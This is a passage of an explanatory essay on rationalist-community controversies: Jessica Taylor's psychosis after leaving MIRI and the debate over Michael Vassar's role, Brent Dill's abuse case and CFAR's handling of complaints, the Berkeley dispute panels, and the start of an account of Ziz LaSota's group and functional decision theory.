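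Taylor also mentioned the suicides of two long-standing LessWrong users, which she connected with scrupulosity (an obsessive fear of being bad or doing harm) and with the group around Ziz LaSota. She didn't describe either person as psychotic.

### Taylor's breakdown

Taylor's second post, *Occupational Infohazards*, describes in detail how she fell ill. Three to four months after leaving MIRI, she took a psychedelic drug in Berkeley. She had been trying to fix several deep mental problems at once, which she later called overly ambitious. She then went three nights without sleep, began to hallucinate, got lost in town and phoned a friend.

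The friend gave their own version in the replies to the post. Taylor had needed a few minutes to find the names of the nearest streets, and the friend found her shuffling around in a daze. Until then, the friend had seen no obvious emergency, since many people lie awake with anxiety in a stressful year.

Friends looked after her at home for about a week. She came to believe that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. She was afraid that moving would harm the people near her, and for days she hardly moved. One friend called for emergency help when her breathing became abnormal, but the hospital sent her home. Her parents later took her back, and she spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and another two in a halfway house, followed by months of severe depression. She also wrote that the experience had taught her a lot.

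### Taylor's case against MIRI

Taylor argues that her delusions grew out of her job. MIRI expected her to think about AI strategy, and people there took seriously the possibility that a badly designed AI might torture enormous numbers of people, which they thought unlikely but bad enough to matter. She heard Soares talk about "hellscapes" that an almost well-designed AI might create because it understood that consciousness mattered but missed what people want. She also knew MIRI kept some mathematics about extortion secret as an infohazard, meaning information thought harmful to spread even if true. While psychotic, she imagined she was creating hell.

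She asked whether it was any surprise that she came to think she could destroy everything with "subtle mental movements" after more than a year of warnings about the danger of even a blog post on timelines. She thought the frightening ideas were part of the trouble, but the main problem was that she usually couldn't talk about them. The closest she remembers MIRI's leaders coming to looking after her mental health was when they referred her to Salamon for advice on coping psychologically with keeping secrets. She didn't take up the referral because she didn't trust Salamon to put her interests first.

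The striking resemblance between the work and the delusions is weaker evidence about their cause than it looks. Delusions commonly reflect what a person has been reading and worrying about, so a researcher who thinks about AI and hell and becomes psychotic will probably have delusions about them, whatever made her ill. Taylor herself listed other sources for the same themes, including a novel by Alexander with a disturbing chapter set in hell, a psychotherapist's book about evil, and conversations with Vassar and others about people doing wrong on purpose.

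Another friend, who talked with Taylor at the time, recalled her saying that almost any action might be wrong because it might harm someone. This friend thought the content of her anxiety helped sustain it. That seems plausible, and it would mean that MIRI played some part in the outcome. By her own account, Taylor already had most of the symptoms on a list of cult after-effects in 2017, before she became psychotic.

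### Alexander's comment and Vassar's denial

Alexander replied in the comments on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that Taylor had left out something essential. He believed that most, and maybe all, of the people she counted had been involved with Vassar's circle or with LaSota's, which he regarded as an offshoot of Vassar's. He expected both groups to reject that description. He thought the main link to MIRI and CFAR was that Vassar's circle had recruited from the people around the two organizations.

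Alexander said the circle believed, roughly, that ordinary society is corrupt and traumatising, and that people have to "jailbreak" themselves from it through tough conversations and, at least sometimes, lots of psychedelics. In his account, Vassar thought that MIRI and CFAR had wasted a chance to be better. Alexander claimed that Vassar had made people paranoid about the two organisations and persuaded them to take drugs. He said this had caused a good deal of borderline psychosis, which the circle mostly took for success, and occasionally full psychosis. The circle then discouraged people from seeking treatment, he said, because it considered psychiatrists especially corrupt.

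Alexander admitted that he didn't have hard evidence for all of this and that, as a psychiatrist, he was biased. He thought Taylor's own post confirmed some of it, because she had written that psychosis need not be bad in supportive surroundings and had cited R. D. Laing, a 1960s psychiatrist with similar views. Alexander didn't think Vassar caused psychosis on purpose, and he acknowledged that many people who worked with Vassar had stayed well and that Vassar had been good for him personally. He had nevertheless banned Vassar from his blog's meetups, partly because of his concerns about him. He advised readers to refuse if Vassar or an associate offered them drugs and an explanation of why the world is corrupt.

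After speaking to Vassar, who disagreed with this assessment, Alexander added an update to the comment. The two agreed that a cluster of related psychoses had occurred around 2017, all in the same broad part of the rationalists' social network. That part included many trans women, many mathematically minded people and some people Vassar had influenced, though Vassar himself may not have been central to it. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that others passed on. Vassar denied this and planned to give him a fuller explanation later.

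They agreed on a much weaker claim than Alexander's first version. Friends share houses, employers, drugs and worries as well as ideas, so a cluster among friends would be consistent with nearly every proposed explanation. To learn anything from the features they listed, one would also need to know how many similar people in the same network had stayed well.

### Davis's objections

Davis had talked and corresponded with Vassar a lot between 2017 and 2020. He wrote that Vassar had nothing to do with causing Davis's own episode and that Alexander was being unfair. He searched his email for "jailbreak" and found no message from Vassar containing it, so he was confident that the word was LaSota's. He confirmed that Vassar had sometimes recommended cannabis and psilocybin to him, and said he had always refused because of his psychiatric history. He thought it natural for people to recommend something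 they believed would improve a friend's life. Alexander answered that he still thought the circle had been bad for Davis.

Davis accepted that talking to Vassar might be correlated with psychiatric trouble, but he suspected that this was mostly a selection effect. Vassar had once told him that he deliberately sought out people high in psychoticism, a personality trait that the psychologist Hans Eysenck believed was related to vulnerability to psychosis. If so, Vassar's friends would have more breakdowns than average even if he caused none of them.

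Some readers found this more alarming than reassuring. One wrote that Vassar was very good at spotting people on the verge of psychosis and then pushing them, and that it looked deliberate, though they partly took back the last point after Davis replied. Davis argued that everyone with an idea to spread looks for people likely to understand it, and he compared Vassar's choice of friends with the community's own recruiting, such as giving copies of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction to winners of mathematics contests. Another commenter answered that people who are good at mathematics are better at judging arguments in general, whereas people high in psychoticism may only be easier to persuade of these particular ones. The commenter said a fairer comparison would be recruiting people prone to apocalyptic terror to warn them that AI was coming soon.

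Selection also doesn't clear Vassar as fully as Davis seems to think. Even if selection explains most of the correlation, a few people could still have come to harm. Someone who chooses vulnerable friends also has more reason to be careful about suggesting psychedelics to them and arguing forcefully with them about whether their lives rest on a lie.

A reader of Taylor's second post suggested another way the correlation could arise. Helping a friend through a breakdown is risky and thankless, most people instinctively keep away, and far more people hear about the failures than the successes. Anyone who helps repeatedly will therefore become associated with breakdowns. Vassar did try to help with Taylor's breakdown, so this may explain part of his reputation.

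### The comparison with Leverage

Taylor pointed out that rationalists had just been congratulating themselves on being saner than Leverage, where people had shunned colleagues over supposedly contagious "objects". Now many of them were saying that conversation with Vassar could cause psychosis, and some wanted to keep him away from his friends. She didn't think the power over minds they attributed to Vassar was any weaker than what people at Leverage had feared. Alexander agreed that this was "very awkward". He said he wasn't calling for anyone to isolate Vassar, but thought that anyone who believes in cults must accept that charisma and group pressure can sometimes overcome a person's judgement.

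Taylor argued that if people have little subtle influence over each other's minds, the case against Vassar fails, especially where someone became psychotic after talking mainly to Vassar's friends. If they have a lot, she argued, Leverage was studying something real and deserved less mockery. Alexander admitted to being somewhat inconsistent but preferred that to settling on an answer too early. Another commenter suggested that perhaps one person in ten thousand has this sort of effect. Taylor replied that there must then be some mechanism worth investigating, and that a few of those people might have been at Leverage.

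Her comparison is a good argument against the claim that one man "caused" psychosis by conversation, but a weaker one against the rest of what Alexander alleged. Other people can witness someone recommending drugs, encouraging distrust or discouraging treatment, whereas nobody could observe a demon passing between two people at Leverage. Each of these actions could also plausibly make someone worse without any unusual power.

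One commenter proposed an equally ordinary mechanism. Many people in the community thought of themselves as good because they worked on AI safety or effective altruism, and Vassar argued persuasively that much of this work was a sham. Someone who believed both things might conclude that they were evil, and the commenter had read accounts from several people who said this had happened during their episodes. If this is right, the worst reactions would be among those whose self-respect depended most on the cause. The community's own beliefs would also be part of the explanation, since Vassar's criticism would have upset these people much less if they had not staked so much on the work.

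Taylor thought Leverage had handled its strangeness better in one respect, because people there could discuss mental influence fairly openly, while people around MIRI and CFAR called others crazy for considering it. She inferred this partly from not knowing of anyone at Leverage who had gone to hospital or jail as a result. But open discussion doesn't seem to have protected Zoe Curzi, whose terror of demons lasted for months.

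### The December follow-up

Taylor wrote *Occupational Infohazards* largely to answer Alexander. She had started taking psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar, partly influenced by a friend who did some teaching at CFAR events. The friend began a sentence by saying that CFAR couldn't legally recommend a certain drug, "but...", and Taylor doesn't remember the rest. Another person who had been psychotic reported that Vassar had told her to take fewer drugs. Taylor also wrote that she had sensed something wrong at MIRI before she talked to Vassar about it, and had found the conversations a relief.

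Her best evidence is against the charge that Vassar's circle regarded breakdowns as a success. In a message from October 9, 2017, which Davis had kept, Vassar asked him how similar his episode had been to Taylor's and added, "We really don't want this happening so frequently." The message is hard to reconcile with pleasure at people's breakdowns, but it also indicates that by then Vassar himself saw a pattern. He did think that mental states slightly in the direction of psychosis could help intellectual work. Taylor noted that Alexander had written about similar advantages among relatives of people with schizophrenia.

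The evidence about treatment is mixed. After the week at home, Taylor's friends decided, in contact with Vassar, that she should go to a psychiatric institution, a decision she considers reasonable. Vassar spoke to her for less than an hour that week and suggested a medication for her sleep, which made the psychosis worse. She thinks he might have predicted this with more careful thought, but she calls the suggestion a reasonable guess. However, a commenter remembered many people in Vassar's circle talking, apparently out of nowhere, about how bad involuntary commitment was, and somebody who has heard that for months may refuse help when they need it.

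Taylor guessed that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more to her psychosis than Vassar had, and that the structure of the situation mattered more than any individual, though she called this highly uncertain. She had been in regular contact with all three. Soares recalled that Taylor and another researcher often invited Vassar to MIRI's office and talked with him at length. Taylor admitted that she had a motive to protect Vassar, who was her friend, and that this had probably made her write more like a lawyer. Vassar had made a few comments on her draft but had not asked her to write it.

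Duncan Sabien, who by then worked for MIRI, criticised the post severely, complaining that its 13,000 words had no clear thesis but left readers with strong impressions that the evidence didn't support. In the same discussion, though, he helped Taylor's case by saying that if someone were going to spend 100 hours in close contact with Salamon or either of two other senior people at CFAR, he would want to be sure they had plenty of support available, just in case. He explained that he didn't mean these people were casually dangerous, only that they had powerful effects on others "for better and worse", so Vassar was evidently not the only person in the community with that reputation.

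Alexander's reply was more conciliatory. He had since researched Vassar's role, and he generally agreed with Taylor's facts about it but not with many of her interpretations. He said he knew nothing about the climate at MIRI. He now thought that Vassar's ideas and psychedelics might have contributed to Taylor's problems but were not the single cause, and he believed she would agree.

They also resolved a disagreement about auras and demons. Taylor had understood Alexander to mean that anyone who talked about them was having a psychiatric emergency, which would have applied to many Christians and New Age believers. He said he had meant psychosis. Both agreed that by October 2017 she was psychotic and that a good friend should have suggested treatment. She denied that this was true while she still worked at MIRI, from January to June. He accepted her account, apologised for any confusion and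 edited his comment.

### What the votes show

Taylor recorded that her October post on LessWrong had a score above +200 from reader votes before Alexander commented. By the time she wrote the follow-up, the post had fallen to +61 and his comment had reached +382. She concluded that people felt he had discredited her and that his comment was worth more than her post.

The fall of about 140 points was large and came after a specific criticism, so it probably shows that many active readers thought she should have mentioned Vassar. Yudkowsky was among those who said the omission was serious enough to mislead.

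The totals are a poor guide to what readers believed about the cause. Few of the voters can have known the people involved, and a clearly written comment from a psychiatrist would attract votes either way. Readers may upvote a comment because they think it's true, because they find it useful or because they want more people to see it. One reader of the follow-up agreed that leaving out Vassar was misleading but thought Alexander had been overconfident about the connection between Vassar and LaSota, and a single vote can't express both opinions. LessWrong also gives established users' votes more weight, so the 382 points don't correspond to 382 voters. Some readers presumably voted before Alexander added Vassar's denial and never came back.

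The people running LessWrong saw a similar problem. With Taylor's consent, they used her follow-up to test a system in which readers voted separately on a comment's overall quality and on whether they agreed with it. They said threads like this one tended to go badly under the old voting system. One user objected that a post about named people's suicides and psychoses was the wrong place for an experiment.

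Whatever the votes measured, they affected what later readers saw first, because a high score puts a comment near the top of the discussion. Many of those readers probably read Taylor's story together with Alexander's explanation of it, and far fewer probably read the December exchange in which he accepted most of her facts about Vassar.

### Several causes at once

Each explanation fits part of Taylor's own history. She was under pressure at work, unusually afraid of doing harm, and trying to repair her mind. She took a psychedelic and then stopped sleeping. Psychedelics and several nights without sleep can each bring on psychotic symptoms, particularly in someone who is already vulnerable. The friend who found her argued that when others in very similar situations stay well, part of the cause must lie in the person. Taylor wasn't sure what a "latent tendency" to psychosis meant, but she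 accepted that her scrupulosity had contributed a lot.

When a reader asked what share of intellectually curious graduate students would suffer as she had in the same environment, she guessed 30% and said it was hard to know. Someone else suggested that MIRI run an anonymous survey.

The other cases make any single cause unlikely. Taylor's two former MIRI employees had little to do with Vassar. Davis refused the drugs Vassar recommended. The man who went to jail had never worked for MIRI or CFAR. A rumour blamed his episode on drugs Vassar had recommended, but two people who looked into it found no evidence that he had taken any. One of them had heard that he was seeking psychiatric help that day and that several people had failed to get it for him.

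This man gave the most balanced account of Vassar's possible role. He blamed a combination of physical and mental stress, powerful ideas and other troubles in his life, including the strain of believing that humanity was heading for an apocalypse. He had hardly spoken to Vassar and knew of him mostly through others. But he had formed a mental picture of Vassar, and he got much worse after trying to steady himself by using that picture to guide his thoughts. He didn't directly blame Vassar, who could hardly have foreseen this, but he thought that Vassar's way of challenging people's sense of reality could harm some of them, and he hoped Vassar would be more careful.

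Taylor replied that she had the thought "Michael Vassar is God" during a psychedelic trip in 2017, which she remembered as a good one, and that she had told a couple of people about the thought. This somewhat supports Alexander's idea that notions about Vassar spread from friend to friend, whether or not Vassar had any part in it.

### A new accusation in 2026

In April 2026 a community member who uses the name plex published *Evil is bad, actually*, which accuses Vassar and a woman in his circle of deliberately destabilising people. Alexander had said explicitly that he was not accusing Vassar of intent. According to plex, Vassar attracts people by being interesting, then threatens and psychologically attacks those who oppose him. The post includes no response from Vassar or the woman.

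Plex mainly adds another first-hand report. In 2017 plex tried to talk to Vassar about the harm he seemed to be doing, but Vassar refused to discuss it. A senior member of the community warned that things tend to go wrong for people who oppose him. After a period of strange pressure, plex had a psychotic break in a Berkeley group house. Plex now believes that somebody, probably the woman, had secretly given them LSD, but offers no evidence for this. By plex's account, she had also spent months, while they lived together, acting as a hostile AI trying to take over plex's brain.

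Plex also lists harm to other people, including one suicide, a second suicide that plex suspects was indirectly connected, and at least two more cases of psychosis. Plex doesn't separate what Vassar supposedly did from what the woman did, and gives too little detail for anyone to check the claims. A friend's recent bad state after contact with Vassar prompted the post. Plex admitted not really knowing what had happened, and later added that the friend was apparently doing better.

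Plex warns at the start that many of the sources "ended up looking kinda insane", and says that Vassar's circle deliberately drives its critics to this state so that nobody will believe them. Abusers do sometimes discredit their victims. But a reader who accepts this explanation in advance will treat confused and clear accusations alike as evidence against Vassar, so no testimony could weaken the case.

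Readers asked plex what exactly Vassar had done, which of the two people was responsible for what, and why plex referred vaguely to other people's experiences instead of describing their own in detail. Others objected that criticising how victims express themselves protects abusers. Several people said they had had unpleasant dealings with the woman. One had lived with her for a few months in 2024 and found it somewhat destabilising, but said that hearing others describe her as a supremely dangerous cult leader had made things worse. This person recommended describing her behaviour in more mundane terms.

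The replies contained less about Vassar. An organiser at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, said Vassar had been unwelcome at Lightcone's events for years, probably since 2021. Someone who met him at a party in 2025 stayed to see whether he matched his reputation, and found him neither very insightful nor manipulative. This was a single conversation, however, and Vassar had been drinking. The person also wondered whether he had simply not wanted anything from them.

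## Brent Dill and how misconduct complaints were handled

Brent Dill led a camp at the Burning Man festival and often helped at community events. In January 2018 a former partner reported him for abuse to a panel that CFAR had set up to hear disputes. In April the panel advised CFAR not to ban him. In September three accounts of his behaviour appeared online, and CFAR banned him within days. Because the complaint went through a formal procedure at the time, we can see where the procedure failed.

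### Black Lotus

Members of Dill's camp, Black Lotus, shared a set of ideas partly based on *Mage: The Ascension*, a roleplaying game about magicians who reshape reality. Brennan, who interviewed people from the camp, reports that the ideas were supposed to help members cut through social norms and take control of their lives. Dill supposedly understood the ideas best, which gave him a lot of power over everyone else.

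Dill also taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and each other. He said that men act mostly to get sex, and women mostly to get resources for their children. He attributed the choices of people outside the camp to selfish motives, and when an outsider was popular or respected, he would find or invent a way they exploited weaker people. One former member considered this the worst harm Black Lotus did, worse than the violations of sexual boundaries or the pressure to take drugs, and took a long time to trust people again. A member who believed the theory would also have had little reason to ask an outsider for help, since the outsider's concern would look selfish.

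According to Brennan, Dill persuaded some followers that he was an extraordinary genius who would achieve fantastic things once he got over his personal troubles. It followed that they should give him whatever time, money and emotional energy he needed, because the benefit to the world would outweigh anything they lost. People who already believed that one talented person could affect the whole future were probably easier to persuade of this.

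Brennan also writes that when a follower objected to Dill's behaviour, Dill would ask several others to talk to the objector. If three of them told Dill that he was in the wrong and the fourth agreed with him, he would send the fourth, so the objector heard only from someone who took Dill's side. If this account is accurate, it is better evidence of deliberate manipulation than anything in Dill's philosophy, because he would have known that most of the followers he asked thought he was wrong, and hidden it from the objector.

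Some members also valued their time there. One had been stuck in a dead-end job for years when Dill told him he was smart and could run construction for the camp. Soon he was working sixteen-hour days, managing about a dozen people, and found he was good at it. Another still cherishes what he experienced at Black Lotus when Dill was away, and said that Dill had gathered people who built what he wanted but couldn't have. Most of Brennan's interviewees blamed their groups' beliefs for the harm, but this member's experience suggests that at Black Lotus the leader mattered at least as much.

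### Warning signs at CFAR, 2015–2017

Dill began commenting on LessWrong in 2012 and moved into a rationalist group house in Berkeley two years later. According to CFAR's 2019 statement about its mistakes, he attended two CFAR workshops between 2015 and 2017 and worked at three other events in that period as a volunteer or contractor. He also went to two alumni reunions and at least three parties after workshops.

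Some CFAR staff became friends with Dill, who said openly that he sought such friendships to raise his social standing. He told several employees that he wanted to take "control of CFAR", which most of them heard as an unwanted offer of help. Many staff, including some of his friends, sometimes found him manipulative or unethical, and they kept him away from a number of events. But they decided this case by case, and nobody looked up what he had written. CFAR later concluded that a search would have alarmed them, partly because several earlier communities had thrown him out.

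The clearest warning came in 2017 at ESPR, a summer programme for high school students that CFAR helped to run. CFAR let Dill assist there even though many of its staff thought he often dismissed ordinary ethics. He persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp director whether a student, who was a minor, could leave early to join him at Burning Man, and then invited the student. Other staff stepped in to stop this, but the student had already decided not to go. The student does not feel harmed by this, and CFAR believes no students were harmed.

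CFAR did not invite Dill to another youth programme, but it still let him attend its events for adults. It has since called this a mistake. The employee who had asked for permission left by agreement in November 2018, partly because of the incident.

### The complaint and the panel's answer

The Alumni Community Disputes Council (ACDC) heard the complaint in January 2018. It reported to CFAR's leaders, Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Anna Salamon, who accepted its recommendation in April. They did not know that the complaint alleged abuse, because the council had left the allegations out of its report to protect the complainant's privacy.

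CFAR later said that its leaders should still have seen that something was wrong. The report repeated Dill's usual stories about himself almost word for word and "largely read like a pro-Brent press release". Bloomberg later quoted from a summary of the investigation, which described Dill as "aligned with CFAR's goals and strategy" and as someone to treat as an ally. It also credited him with "heroic responsibility". This suggests that the panel gave weight to his usefulness to the cause, which it should have set aside because it had no bearing on whether he abused a partner.

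Dill attended at least two of CFAR's parties after the complaint arrived. CFAR recognised that the decision could also have protected him elsewhere, because people would have assumed that an impartial panel had looked into the accusations and cleared him.

### The posts of September 2018

The three accounts appeared on the blogging site Medium. Two people who had been in relationships with Dill accused him of abuse. Both were 19 at the time, and he was about twice their age. They said he used drugs and emotional manipulation to pressure them into extreme sadomasochistic sex that went far beyond what they were comfortable with.

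A commenter replying to Aella on LessWrong said that many people had known for years about Dill's taste for this kind of sex. According to the commenter, the posts changed people's minds because they learned that he had allegedly ignored safewords, the words partners agree on as a signal to stop, and had pressured people into things they did not want.

ACDC responded with an email to a number of people in the community that made matters worse. CFAR acknowledged in an apology two days later that the email named the complainant, who had trusted the panel to be discreet. The email also made a recommendation about access to CFAR's events sound like a verdict on Dill and on everyone who had accused him. In it, the panel claimed that it had already known everything in the posts when it made its decision.

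CFAR said in the apology that this last claim was false. In the 2019 statement, it specified that the original complaint had included most of the first post but not the other two. So the panel had already heard serious allegations from one former partner and failed to find out about others. CFAR thought a rule about when to contact an accused person's other past partners might have prevented this.

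CFAR disbanded the panel and banned Dill from all its activities until a better process could review the case. It stressed that the ban was a precaution and not a judgement. In 2019 it said it believed that Dill had routinely manipulated people and had "physically, sexually, and emotionally abused at least two of his partners".

### Did CFAR give in to a campaign?

An anonymous critic of Aella argued instead that CFAR had investigated and reached a result, that Aella then started a rival investigation that was less careful but spread faster, and that CFAR gave in. Aella denied this. She said she had shared a room or house with the author of one post and was the first to link to it on Facebook, but had only just moved to the area and did not gather the accounts. Hundreds of other comments followed. She supported banning Dill, though less strongly than most, and had considered giving him money.

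Public pressure evidently did make CFAR act faster. But the critic's version holds only if the first investigation was sound, and the panel's own statements are evidence against that. CFAR's leaders also had new information from the posts and from the many stories about Dill that other people then shared.

### Dill's side

Dill did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment in 2023. *Brent Dill* (Defender, 2026), a question-and-answer page by a supporter who works with him, is the fullest recent defence. Defender writes that Dill "didn't do anything wrong", that the monster in the public story is made up, and that Dill chose not to fight back. Defender also claims that everyone who knows about the matter accepts Dill's version, but that nobody wants to tell it publicly, partly because it includes private information about well-known people.

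The page never gives Dill's version, so readers can't compare it with the accusations. It says the facts exonerate him on "almost all" of the claims against him but doesn't say which claims remain. Defender may well be right that rumour has exaggerated some of the claims, since widely disliked people do attract false stories that few people check before repeating.

Defender's main first-hand evidence is that Dill has behaved well in Defender's community. That has some value as a report about Dill now, but it is weak evidence of how he treated partners in private years earlier. Dill may also have been on his best behaviour there, as Sabien came to suspect Dill had been around him.

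### What CFAR admitted

Some people who saw a draft of the 2019 statement advised CFAR not to publish it, because such a long, detailed confession might imply that CFAR was mostly to blame for what Dill did. CFAR did not think it was mostly to blame, and it knew of no serious harm from his contact with the organisation. But many people told CFAR that they had met him at one of its events or trusted him more after seeing him there, so it would not have been surprised to learn of such harm.

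In the statement, CFAR blamed two main failings. Staff had spent a lot of time on the curriculum and very little on vetting volunteers and guests, because they did not see safety as a core part of their job. They had also relied too much on their own judgement of people. Several felt that Dill had manipulated them, for instance into ignoring their instinctive reactions to how he talked. CFAR concluded that it needed procedures that would work even when the people running them were being deceived.

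That is the best idea in the statement, because an organisation that teaches clear thinking is likely to overrate its staff's ability to spot a manipulator, and a rule such as "contact previous partners" works equally well when the accused has charmed the investigator. CFAR said it had made it easier for staff to veto an invitation or register a concern. It also named someone at the Centre for Effective Altruism who would take feedback from people who did not want to contact CFAR directly. CFAR then had little chance to test its new rules, because it went into what it later called about five years of hibernation.

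CFAR's staff had enough evidence to be suspicious by the summer of 2017, but CFAR took more than a year to act on it. It acted within days of the public posts, then published an account of its failures that was harsher than most organisations would volunteer. The panel's decision would probably have stood if people had not been willing to describe abuse in public after a confidential procedure had failed one of them.

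### How the informal panels worked

Berkeley had another panel in 2018, which differed from CFAR's in several ways. It was attached to REACH, a community space that had opened that April. Berkeley REACH's *REACH Panel Nomination Form* (2018) invited nominations until September 7.

| | CFAR's alumni panel | REACH panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Three unpaid volunteers whom CFAR appointed, one of them on its staff | About ten people, nominated publicly and then elected by "stakeholders" |
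| Handling a case | The panel reported to CFAR's leaders | Three or four members per case, with each side probably choosing one |
| Task | To hear disputes and recommend action where needed | To help resolve personal conflicts in and around REACH |
| Reach of a ban | CFAR's events and spaces | REACH's own space |
| Confidentiality | Left the allegations out of its report | The manager would not reveal reports without the reporters' consent |

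REACH wanted ten panel members because the work was likely to burn people out. Its design also gave the accuser and the accused some say in who judged the case, which CFAR's apparently did not. Neither panel could make witnesses talk or keep anyone out of private group houses, where much of the community's social life took place. Outside its own events, each panel relied on other people to act on its decisions.

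CFAR said the alumni panel had asked whether to ban Dill "based on the information we have available", which doesn't set a clear standard of proof. After the posts appeared, CFAR said a provisional ban was an appropriate precaution for any allegation this serious, "proven or not". That is a sensible rule for a youth camp, where wrongly turning away a volunteer does little harm compared with letting in an abuser. Exclusion does more harm in a community where people also find their jobs and housing, so a provisional ban is fair only if an investigation follows quickly.

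In *Why I am no longer supporting REACH*, Hoffman complained that REACH had excluded a close friend of his in June 2018, pending an investigation, without telling either of them what the friend was accused of. He later named the friend as Michael Vassar. Hoffman asked about progress in September and had heard nothing a month later. He thought that people could exclude whomever they liked from their own homes, but that a community space owed its members an explanation, because without one they could not know the rules or protect themselves from a dangerous person.

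REACH's manager replied that the main accusation had been public on Twitter and that confidential reports had followed. Together, these seemed to warrant an investigation. The manager had never run one, so had set about creating a panel, which took two rounds of nominations. The elected panel then had to handle a more urgent case first. The manager had asked the friend to stay away until there was a proper process, but had not called this a ban. A commenter answered that keeping somebody out for months without starting an investigation was a ban.

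Confidentiality made both bodies hard to check. The people who made CFAR's final decision were not told what the allegations were, so they could not see how little the panel's report had to do with them. At REACH, the accused could not answer the allegations because the details were withheld from them. Complainants need privacy, and in a small community even a brief description can identify a person's former partner. But the CFAR complainant did not get privacy in the end, and the decision was unsound. CFAR's leaders could have learned that the complaint concerned abuse without the whole community learning it.

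In *Community misconduct disputes are not about facts*, the pseudonymous writer mingyuan argues that the people running such procedures usually misunderstand their task. People rarely disagree about what happened, mingyuan writes, but they do disagree about the character of the accused and the accuser, and about how much the accusation matters. Accusers may exaggerate because they expect that the plain truth won't be enough to condemn a whole person, while defenders list the accused's good works. In one example, about a dozen people complained about an organiser, and his defenders replied that the community could not do without him. The panel's report on Dill is another example.

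This explains the tone of that report well, but it does not fit the whole case. Whether Dill ignored a safeword and whether other partners had similar experiences are questions of fact, and those facts persuaded people once they were public. The title of an earlier essay by Mingyuan, *The impossible problem of due process*, suggests a bleak outlook on the problem.

Hoffman initially preferred the way the community dealt with Dill. People had published what they saw and felt, others added what they knew, and readers could decide what to believe. In 2025 he changed his view and called both the institutional response and people's habit of coordinating by mood "pretty bad", though he still wanted people to tell their stories. Publishing accusations is fast and lets other victims recognise a pattern, but it also exposes accusers to strangers and doesn't guarantee the accused that anyone will test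 a false claim.

### Bloomberg's investigation and the replies

Dill's case reached a much larger audience in March 2023, when *Bloomberg Businessweek* published *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse* (Huet, 2023), an investigation of abuse among rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Users of the Effective Altruism Forum quoted the article at length and argued about it in *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*.

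Huet interviewed eight women from all levels of the community and reported that sexual harassment and abuse were "distressingly common" there. Five women, some anonymously for fear of retaliation, said men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. Women who went to the police or to community mediators said others had branded them as trouble and shunned them while protecting the men.

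Several women described people using the cause to excuse misconduct. One said that when she heard stories of misconduct by male leaders, her peers dismissed them as minor compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. Rochelle Shen, who used to run a group house, recalled a mediator repeatedly telling her to consider what an accusation would do to a man's career and to the community. Another woman said she lost job offers and speaking engagements after she confronted a prominent AI researcher about abusing her. This would be serious retaliation if the accusation was the reason.

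In the forum discussion, one commenter complained in a long reply that the article left out information readers needed to judge the community, such as how Huet had found the eight women and whether they all agreed. The commenter said it also often omitted whether an accused man worked for one of the movement's organisations, and what anyone there had known and could have done. The commenter pointed out that the community had already excluded Dill and at least one other man they believed the article described. They thought a handful of cases among thousands of people over more than a decade did not show anything unusually bad.

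Another commenter objected that the article merged two communities. Most of its cases were several years old and concerned rationalists, not effective altruists. The distinction affects which organisation should have acted, but the two groups share houses, funders and employers, and the women may have met these men in both. A woman who dealt only with effective altruists said the article's description of how men talked about women felt very familiar. Other women reported good experiences and were tired of seeing them count for less than old scandals.

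The exclusions count in the community's favour, but they don't show how many cases it missed. Most victims of sexual assault never report it to any authority, as another participant noted, and fewer still will talk to a journalist. But eight interviews can't show how common abuse was, or whether it was more common than in other groups of young people who live, work and date together.

Several people therefore wanted a survey, but they disagreed about who should run it. One argued for an independent professional firm, which would be more credible to outsiders and might hear from people who had left the movement and no longer trusted it. The firm could also check whether several complaints concerned the same man. Another feared that outsiders would not understand the community well enough to ask the right questions, and preferred Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within effective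 altruism. The first person replied that using Rethink Priorities would hardly make the results more credible. Dill's case supports using an independent firm, since CFAR's panel knew the community well and still missed what his other former partner could have told it.

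## The Zizians: from CFAR events to criminal charges

"Zizians" is what outsiders call a small, loose group of radical vegans around Ziz LaSota, a programmer who attended CFAR workshops and then fell out with the rationalists. The Associated Press links the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. LaSota rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. Prosecutors have not charged her with any of the killings, and by February 2026 none of the group's criminal cases had come to trial.

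### How LaSota came and went

LaSota earned a computer science degree at the University of Alaska Fairbanks and moved to the Bay Area in 2016 to work in technology. She seems to have fitted in at first. Mint reports that she went to CFAR workshops, praised a lecture by Yudkowsky on finding ideas for start-ups, and joked on Facebook about repealing the first law of thermodynamics. She came out as transgender, became a vegan, and gathered a few friends to live on a tugboat near Half Moon Bay, south of San Francisco.

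According to The Nation (2025), LaSota and an early associate, Gwen Danielson, came to disagree with many common rationalist positions, often in a way others found aggressive. They went to fewer MIRI and CFAR events and talked online with people more receptive to their ideas. LaSota had also talked with Michael Vassar, though people dispute how much he influenced her. *Viliam's Shortform*, a LessWrong user's later attempt to make sense of the story, says someone told LaSota she was "net negative", meaning she would do more harm than good. That must have been hard to hear in a community where people judged themselves by their effect on humanity's future.

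She began urging her followers to confront the rationalists and blogged about her "journey to the dark side". A CFAR official wrote on Facebook that some people there felt "creeped out". Mint says that one organisation eventually expelled her from its official events.

The group was never large. Court cases and press reports name about ten people, not all of whom lived with LaSota or even knew her well. Some people use "Zizian" for anyone who has read her blog and found it helpful, so people who only read it can easily be mistaken for conspirators.

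### Threats, two selves and animals

MIRI's researchers worked on decision theory, the study of how to choose well, and in 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares published a version called functional decision theory. Someone who follows this theory asks which way of deciding works out best, given that other people may be able to predict what they will do, rather than which act is best right now. *The Zizians*, a hostile account by the pseudonymous Mojave, puts the theory first among the ideas behind the group.

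Blackmail is the usual example. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 from a victim who would lose $10,000 if a secret came out, and a failed threat costs the blackmailer $200. Once the threat is made, the victim loses less by paying. But a blackmailer who can predict the victim's response will only make the threat if the chance of payment is above one in six, because below that he would expect to lose money. He will therefore not threaten someone who predictably never pays.

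The argument fails if threats come anyway. Suppose ten blackmailers each hold a different secret. A victim who always pays loses $10,000 in total, while one who never pays loses nothing if all ten stay away but the same $10,000 if even one ignores the prediction and publishes. When refusing means death, far fewer stubborn opponents are enough to make refusal a bad policy. Police officers are among the most stubborn opponents, since they usually call for more officers when they expect resistance.

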